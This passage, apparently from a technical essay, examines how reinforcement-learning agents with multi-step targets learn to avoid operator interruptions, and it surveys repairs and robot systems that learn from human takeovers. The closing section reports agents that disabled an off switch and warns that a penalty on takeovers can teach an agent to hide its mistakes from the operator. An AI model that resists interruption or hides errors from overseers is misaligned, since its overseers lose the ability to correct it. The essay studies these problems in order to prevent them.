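### Other tests under interruption

Möhn's *Questions on the (Non-)Interruptibility of Sarsa(λ) and Q-learning* tests both algorithms on cart-pole, a task in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. The interrupted version stopped the episode whenever the cart moved more than one unit to the right. With interruptions, the cart's mean position was slightly further left, going from −0.06 to −0.12 with Sarsa(λ) and from −0.07 to −0.16 with Q-learning.

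Möhn draws no firm conclusion, and an earlier version of the experiment gave quite different numbers on every run. The test also could not isolate the effect of multi-step targets, because it kept $\lambda$ at 0.9 throughout and its interruptions ended the episode instead of replacing an action. One of Möhn's ideas for further work is to repeat the test with interruptions that switch the agent to another policy, as Orseau and Armstrong proposed.

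*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) reuses the off-switch and whisky rooms for language-model agents. These agents learn by rewriting a list of rules in plain language and have no n-step targets.

None of the studies discussed so far varies $n$ while something overrides the agent's actions, apart from that one remark about the whisky.

### A decisive experiment

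DeepMind's code already contains a version of the off-switch room that nearly suits such a test. This version has no button. A six-step route to the goal leads through the interruption cell, and a ten-step route goes around it. The routes split one step after the start, two moves before the interruption cell.

The freeze would have to be replaced, because it lowers the return over a short window so little. Suppose we replace the wall above the interruption cell with an exit that ends the episode without a prize. An imposed "up" then ends the episode before the agent can reach the goal, and the agent could also choose "up" itself. Ignoring discounting and the agent's own exploration, the short route returns 45 from the fork, the long route returns 41, and an interrupted attempt returns −3. If the operator overrides a share $p$ of the visits, an uncorrected window of three or five steps should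 give the short route a value of $45 - 48p$.

| Share of visits overridden | $n=1$, or $n=3$ and 5 with trace cutting | $n=3$ or 5, uncorrected | Uncorrected agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45 | 45 | Short route |
| 2% | 45 | 44.0 | Short route |
| 5% | 45 | 42.6 | Short route |
| 10% | 45 | 40.2 | Long route |
| 25% | 45 | 33 | Long route |
| 50% | 45 | 21 | Long route |

The predicted switch comes at about 8%, or about 12% with a discount factor of 0.99. The experiment would compare five agents. One would use one-step targets, and the other four would use three-step or five-step targets, each with and without trace cutting. Everything else about Rainbow would stay the same, and the log would record the executed actions. Running each agent at six override rates with 20 seeds per rate would take 600 runs. At a million steps per run, with the small networks that Leike and colleagues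 used, this is a modest amount of computation.

Each agent should learn in two ways:

1. **From a shared log.** A fixed behaviour policy takes each route half of the time, and all the agents with the same override rate train on the same records. The measurement is the learned Q-value of each route at the fork. Since the agents don't choose their own data, any difference between them comes from the targets.
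2. **From their own experience.** The measurement is the share of episodes in which the agent takes the long route. After half a million steps the operator leaves, and the experimenter counts how many more episodes the agent needs to return to the short route, if it ever does.

The baseline should be an agent that was never interrupted. An agent trained on a log with the interrupted episodes removed could have the bias that *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* describes. The uninterrupted agent will still sometimes step into the exit by accident while exploring, so the baseline also shows how much the agent's own exploration lowers the values.

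If the uncorrected values fall with $p$ roughly as in the table while the others stay level, the leak exists in a deep network and interior actions cause it. If the values with trace cutting also fall, something else is lowering them, such as the way overrides change which states the network trains on. If no agent's values fall, the fixed-point calculation for tables does not hold for networks, at least in a room this small.

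Widening the room by one column would put the fork three moves from the interruption cell. With an exact table, the effect should then be absent for three-step targets and full for five-step targets, so this variant would also show how much a network blurs the dependence on distance. To test the role of R2D2's memory, the experimenter could show a sign at the start of episodes in which the operator is present, remove it before the fork, and check whether the agent takes the long route only in those episodes.

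## Keeping overridden actions out of multi-step targets

We can try each proposed repair on the original corridor. "Short" is worth 10 to an uninterrupted agent, but its uncorrected two-step value is 5 when the operator imposes "retreat" on half of the visits to c. The detour is worth 8, so a repair has to raise the value of "short" above 8 to restore the right choice. The table assumes that the agent has already learned the right values at c.

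| Repair | Value of "short" | What the agent must record |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | The summed reward |
| One-step targets | 10 | Executed actions |
| Trace cutting | 10 | Every state, action and reward in the window |
| Importance weights that include the operator | 10 | The same, plus the true probability of each action |
| Importance weights from the agent's own policy | 5 | The same, plus the agent's own probabilities |
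| Ending the window at an override and bootstrapping | 10 | A flag for overrides |
| Ending the episode at an override | 5 | A flag for overrides |
| Discarding interrupted windows | 10 | A flag for overrides |
| Action chunking | 10 | Every executed action in the window |

None of these repairs helps if the operator overrides every visit to c, because the log then has no example of going forward.

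### One-step targets and trace cutting

One-step targets are the simplest repair and the only one with a proof of safe interruptibility. They delay learning by one extra round of updates in the original corridor, and by more when the reward is farther away.

Trace cutting keeps the longer window wherever the logged actions are greedy. In an interrupted episode, the agent ends the window at c and uses 0 + max(10, 0) = 10 as the target. Trace cutting needs no probabilities, only the states and actions inside the window and the separate rewards, which R2D2 stores and Ape-X discards.

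Frequent cuts can slow learning, as MEME's developers found with Retrace. The method also cuts the return at overrides that help. If a new agent wrongly prefers to retreat at c and the operator makes it go forward, the logged "forward" is non-greedy, so the reward of 10 doesn't reach "short" until the agent has corrected its values at c.

Retrace and related methods with clipped weights are softer versions of trace cutting, and C-trace is softer still. With a greedy target policy, Retrace gives "short" a value of 10 even if the agent records only its own probabilities. If the target policy still explores, its probability of retreating may match the recorded one. An imposed retreat then gets a ratio near 1, and the trace continues as if the agent had chosen to retreat.

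Harutyunyan and colleagues propose correcting the rewards instead of cutting traces. For each interior action, they add the difference between the value of the target policy's choice and the value of the logged action. As with DAE, an imposed retreat adds 10 − 0, and the window keeps its full length. However, the correction depends on the accuracy of the Q-values. If the agent's estimate for retreating is still 4, the correction adds 6 and the target is 6, whereas trace cutting would give 10. For a greedy target policy, their convergence proof requires $\lambda < (1-\gamma)/2\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ this limit is about 0.005, which is almost one-step learning. They report experimental evidence that larger values of $\lambda$ can work when the behaviour policy is close to greedy.

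### Whose probabilities the importance weights use

If the recorded probabilities include the operator, "forward" has a ratio of 2 and the targets average 10, as in the Rainbow example.

An agent normally records the probability that its own policy gave to the action. Its policy almost always goes forward at c, so it records a probability near 1 and computes a ratio near 1. The imposed retreats get a ratio of 0. Half of the targets are 10 and half are 0, so the average is 5, the same as with no correction. The ratio removes the interrupted episodes but doesn't give the others the extra weight needed to compensate.

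In the corridor, the agent could estimate the operator's behaviour by counting that five of ten visits to c ended in a retreat. A large agent rarely sees the same state twice, so it would need a second model to predict when a person will step in and what that person will do. Errors in this model would enter the targets, in addition to the noise from the importance weights.

The agent can learn 10 using its own probabilities if it multiplies the whole update by the ratio, instead of multiplying the rewards. An interrupted window then produces no update, and the agent learns 10 from all the others. But this amounts to discarding the interrupted windows, which can cause a different error.

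### Ending the window at a flagged override

If the control software sets a flag whenever it replaces the agent's action, the agent can end each window in the state where the override begins, before the imposed action, and bootstrap from there. For "short", this gives a target of 0 + 10 in every interrupted episode. The imposed retreat can stay in the data as a one-step record, from which the agent correctly learns that retreating from c is worth 0.

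As with the warehouse robot the supervisor switched off, the agent must not store this as the end of the episode, or the average falls back to 5.

This repair would be easy to add to Ape-X. Its actors assemble the windows, and each stored item already has a field for the accumulated discount, so an actor could send a window of one or two steps in the usual format. The learner wouldn't need the interior actions. Ordinary trace cutting can't work this way, because the greedy policy at training time may differ from the one the actor followed.

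An override flag doesn't correct for exploration or old data, and some overrides don't set one. If a person pushes the robot's arm aside, or a safety layer substitutes a command without reporting it, the n-step window continues through the imposed action. An agent could combine the flag with trace cutting, or use the flag alone and accept the milder bias from its own past actions.

### Discarding interrupted windows

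Discarding works in the original corridor. Five of the ten windows for "short" survive, all with the correct target of 10. The target is correct because "short" always leads to c, so the operator's decision at c carries no information about where "short" leads.

Now suppose "short" leads to c only half the time. Otherwise the agent slides into an icy cell, where going forward gives −10 and retreating gives 0. An agent that can see where it has landed should go forward at c and retreat from the ice, so "short" is worth 5 and the detour is better. The agent hasn't learned this yet and always tries to go forward. The operator leaves it alone at c but makes it retreat on 95% of its visits to the ice.

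If the agent discards every interrupted window, it loses almost all of its data from visits to the ice. Out of 200 trips, 100 reach c and earn 10, 95 end in a discarded override and 5 lose 10. The remaining windows average (1,000 − 50)/105, or about 9.05. The agent therefore takes the short route, because the trips on which the operator rescued it are missing from the data. An uncorrected two-step target averages 4.75, which is close to the true value because the override is the best action on the ice.

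El Mhamdi and colleagues give an extreme version of this in an appendix. If an agent is interrupted only when it arrives in one state, and it deletes the records of those arrivals, it concludes that it can never reach that state. They prove that deleting interrupted records is harmless if the chance of an interruption depends only on the current state and action, not on what the action leads to.

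A one-step record in the icy corridor meets this condition. Deleting the record of the imposed retreat doesn't affect the earlier record, in which "short" led to the ice. A two-step window does not meet the condition, because it starts before the operator sees where "short" has led and acts on it. So discarding windows longer than one step can be unsafe even when the operator reacts only to the current state. If the agent instead ends the window at the override, the arrival on the ice stays in the data.

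El Mhamdi and colleagues had a good reason to delete records, because their agents could not see one another's actions. In one example, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward of 1 if their choices match. If an operator keeps forcing the second agent to choose 1, the first learns that choosing 0 rarely earns the reward. The researchers' solution is to tell every agent, at each step, whether any agent has been interrupted, and to drop the interrupted steps.

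For neural networks, they suggest replaying experience more often if it comes long after the last interruption. That choice depends on what happened before the record, so it avoids the error in the icy corridor unless the agent also filters by what happens later in the window.

### Action chunking

All these repairs keep a Q-function that takes one action as its input, whereas action chunking gives it the next $h$ actions together. The target in *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking*, by Li and colleagues, is

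$$Q(s_t, a_t, \dots, a_{t+h-1}) \leftarrow \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} + \gamma^h Q(s_{t+h}, a'_{t+h}, \dots, a'_{t+2h-1}),$$

where the primed actions are the sequence, or chunk, that the agent would choose next.

In the original corridor with $h=2$, the log contains two chunks that start with "short". "Short, forward" always earns 10 and "short, retreat" always earns 0. The operator's retreats affect only the value of "short, retreat", which the agent has no reason to choose, so the best chunk that starts with "short" is still worth 10.

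Li and colleagues compared the three kinds of target on 25 simulated robot tasks with rare rewards. Each agent trained for a million steps on recorded data and then for another million with its own experience added. They repeated the comparison with three base algorithms, which differ mainly in how they choose actions. The table gives the average success rate after each phase.

| Base algorithm | Phase | One-step | n-step | Chunked |
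|---|---|---|---|---|
| FQL | Recorded data only | 37% | 27% | 38% |
| FQL | After own experience | 58% | 57% | 86% |
| Best-of-N | Recorded data only | 51% | 25% | 52% |
| Best-of-N | After own experience | 63% | 50% | 86% |
| IFQL | Recorded data only | 36% | 34% | 39% |
| IFQL | After own experience | 47% | 44% | 59% |

Chunked agents beat n-step agents throughout these experiments, none of which involved overriding the agents, but the bias probably doesn't explain all of the final gap. On recorded data alone, chunking did barely better than one-step learning, while n-step targets did worse, sometimes much worse. Most of chunking's lead over one-step learning appeared once the agents collected their own data. Li and colleagues found that chunked agents explore better because they commit to a movement for several steps instead of hesitating.

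Longer chunks also have a drawback, because the agent can't react until a chunk ends. On tasks with three cubes, chunks of up to ten actions helped, but agents using chunks of 25 had a lower final success rate and those using chunks of 50 never succeeded.

Later work has kept the idea. *Adaptive Q-Chunking for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites the bias of n-step targets as a reason for chunking. *ACCRUE* (2026), a method for teaching robot foundation models one task after another, uses chunked targets and runs each chunk to the end before choosing the next.

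### When an override breaks a chunk

When an operator steps in halfway through a chunk, the log could record either the chunk the agent proposed or the one the robot carried out. If the corridor agent logs its proposal, every interrupted episode is recorded as "short, forward" with a reward of 0. The value of that chunk then falls to 5, and interruptions affect the learned values again. The log must contain the executed actions, including the operator's actions in the part of the chunk they replaced.

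Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction*, follow this rule. Their simulated robot fits windows into wall openings with 2 mm of clearance on each side. It acts ten times a second in chunks of ten actions, and a person can take over at any step:

1. The takeover deletes the actions still waiting in the queue.
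2. The person supplies an action at each step for as long as necessary.
3. The chunk still ends at its original time, and the log records the ten executed actions, whoever chose them.
4. The robot proposes a new chunk at the first such boundary after the person lets go.

After three hours of training, with 12 to 15 minutes of human control, the robot fitted every window on its own. Jin and colleagues did not compare this logging rule with another.

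The proposed and executed chunks can differ even when no person intervenes. Large robot models take so long to compute an action that many robots keep following the old chunk while the next one is computed, so part of each new chunk is out of date when it arrives. *SmoothRL* (Astribot Team, 2026) therefore gives the Q-function the actions the robot executed, including those left over from the previous chunk, and notes that the target is otherwise biased. *RL Token* (2026) likewise stores the executed action when an operator's command overwrites the robot's.

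#### A person who reacts in the middle of a chunk

Correct logging doesn't remove every error. In the icy corridor, the operator lets the agent go forward at c and nearly always stops it on the ice, so the chunk "short, forward" appears in the log almost only when the agent landed at c. Its learned value is 9.05 because it averages the same windows that discarding would have kept. If the agent commits to this chunk with nobody watching, it goes forward on the ice half the time and earns 0 on average.

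In *Decoupled Q-Chunking*, Li and colleagues analyse this error for any data in which later actions respond to intermediate states. They measure how much the states that follow a chunk in the data differ from those that would follow if the agent replayed the chunk blindly. If this difference is at most $\varepsilon$ for every chunk in the data, the loss from chunking is limited. If it is small only on average, the learned policy can still lose nearly half of the largest possible return, because the Q-function may assign a rare lucky success the value of a reliable one.

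They also prove that chunking beats uncorrected n-step targets of the same length if every window in the data loses more than $3\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ compared with optimal behaviour, where single rewards lie between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the threshold is 0.3 per window. Windows in which an operator prevents a crash lose little or nothing, so they do not meet this condition. The operator also reacts most strongly to what the agent is doing in these windows.

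This error disappears in a fully deterministic environment, because the starting state and the chunk determine everything in between. Jin and colleagues' robot is in a situation more like the icy corridor, because friction varies between episodes, the robot can't observe it directly, and the person takes over when the window frame visibly jams.

*Decoupled Q-Chunking* proposes a partial remedy. The Q-function still evaluates long chunks, but the agent commits to a shorter one, which can be as short as a single action, and then chooses again. In the icy corridor, such an agent would still overvalue "short", but it could retreat once it saw the ice. Its return would be 5 instead of 0, still less than the 8 it would have got from the detour.

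### How robot-learning systems store human takeovers

Human overrides are now routine in training real robots. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a widely used system that lets a person take control with a 3D mouse whenever the robot gets stuck or is heading for a bad state. The system keeps one memory for demonstrations and another for the robot's own experience, and draws half of every training batch from each. Steps under human control go into both memories, while the robot's own steps go only into the second.

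The double storage makes the learner train on takeovers more often. It doesn't change the targets, because HIL-SERL uses one-step targets that bootstrap from the current policy's next action. The system reached a 100% success rate on tasks such as inserting memory cards and assembling furniture, mostly after one to two and a half hours of training. So one-step learning can be fast enough for real robots, at least when it starts from 20 to 30 demonstrations.

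HIL-SERL's developers nevertheless advise against long takeovers that carry the robot to success. They say these takeovers inflate the learned values and can make early training unstable. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem. When a person rescues the robot and the task succeeds, the credit spreads back to the robot's mistakes just before the rescue.

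The targets here are one-step, so this is not the leak through interior actions. This isn't always an error. If success gives a reward of 1, the discount factor is 0.99 and a mistake adds ten steps, a robot that can recover by itself should value the mistake only about 10% lower than the right action. That value is too high for a robot that cannot yet recover by itself.

Liu and colleagues' method, PACT, identifies stretches before a takeover in which the robot seems to lose progress on the task. If the Q-function assigns a higher value to the robot's action than to the human's at takeover, PACT subtracts the difference from the targets in that stretch, with the largest reductions near its end. On five real-robot tasks, the average success rate rose from 58.0% with HIL-SERL to 82.5% with PACT, and the share of steps under human control fell from 47.1% to 32.3%. PACT also trains the policy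 directly towards the human's actions, so the corrected targets account for only part of the gain.

### The case for learning from takeovers

PACT deliberately makes the robot learn from being interrupted, which safe interruptibility was meant to prevent. It does this because a takeover shows that the robot was doing badly, which can't be learned from a reward that arrives only on success.

In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) go further and use no task reward. The agent receives −1 for the step just before a takeover and 0 for every other step, so it learns to avoid behaviour that makes people intervene. They argue that people can often recognise a mistake more easily than they can correct it. A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision gives a poor demonstration of driving, but the car can still learn to avoid such situations. In their experiments, RLIF did two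 to three times as well on average as the best variants of DAgger, a method that imitates the expert's corrections, and its advantage grew when the expert was worse.

In the original corridor, RLIF would give "short" an average reward of −0.5 and the detour 0. The agent would take the detour even if the operator interrupted only 1% of visits, whereas an uncorrected two-step agent changes its choice at 20%. One-step targets would make no difference, because the interruption is now in the reward. The designers want the agent to avoid the short route if the operator interrupts because that route is bad. RLIF depends on this assumption, and states it as a requirement that interventions be more likely after poor actions.

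*Res-HIL* (2026) also uses the timing of takeovers to shape the reward. It stores the takeovers in a second memory and trains a corrective policy directly on the human's actions.

Wang and Wang (2026), in *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning*, come closest to defending the leak. They train a chunked Q-function on the full logged return, with no bootstrapping, so everything the person does later in the episode counts towards the value of the robot's earlier chunk. They chose this because they think bootstrapping from the current policy reduces what the robot could learn from a rescue. The robot then imitates either its own action or one from the memory, whichever has the higher Q-value.

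As with two-step targets in the original corridor, a single rescue can raise the value of earlier actions at once, and imitation then teaches the robot to manage without help. On a real task of picking up and inserting a USB plug, the method reached 99% success in 30 minutes, while HIL-SERL took about five hours to reach 100%. Wang and Wang have not yet reported a test that isolates the effect of the full return. A version that kept the full return but dropped the chunks reached 96% in an hour, which suggests chunking isn't the main reason for the speed.

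These systems depend on people who take over to help the robot finish its task, so the imposed actions add little downward bias. But if an operator stops the robot for reasons its reward doesn't cover, full returns lower the learned values, just as uncorrected two-step targets do.

Rewarding an agent for avoiding takeovers is also risky, because the agent can make takeovers harder instead of behaving well. In Langlois and Everitt's gridworlds, the algorithms that took overrides into account were the ones that disabled the off switch. RLIF's penalty is the same for a robot that has stopped making mistakes and one that has learned to make them where the operator can't see.

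Designers who want an agent to learn from takeovers can use a separate penalty, a second memory or a direct imitation term, and adjust or remove each one. With uncorrected n-step targets, they don't have this control, because the window length and the override's position determine how much the agent learns from it.
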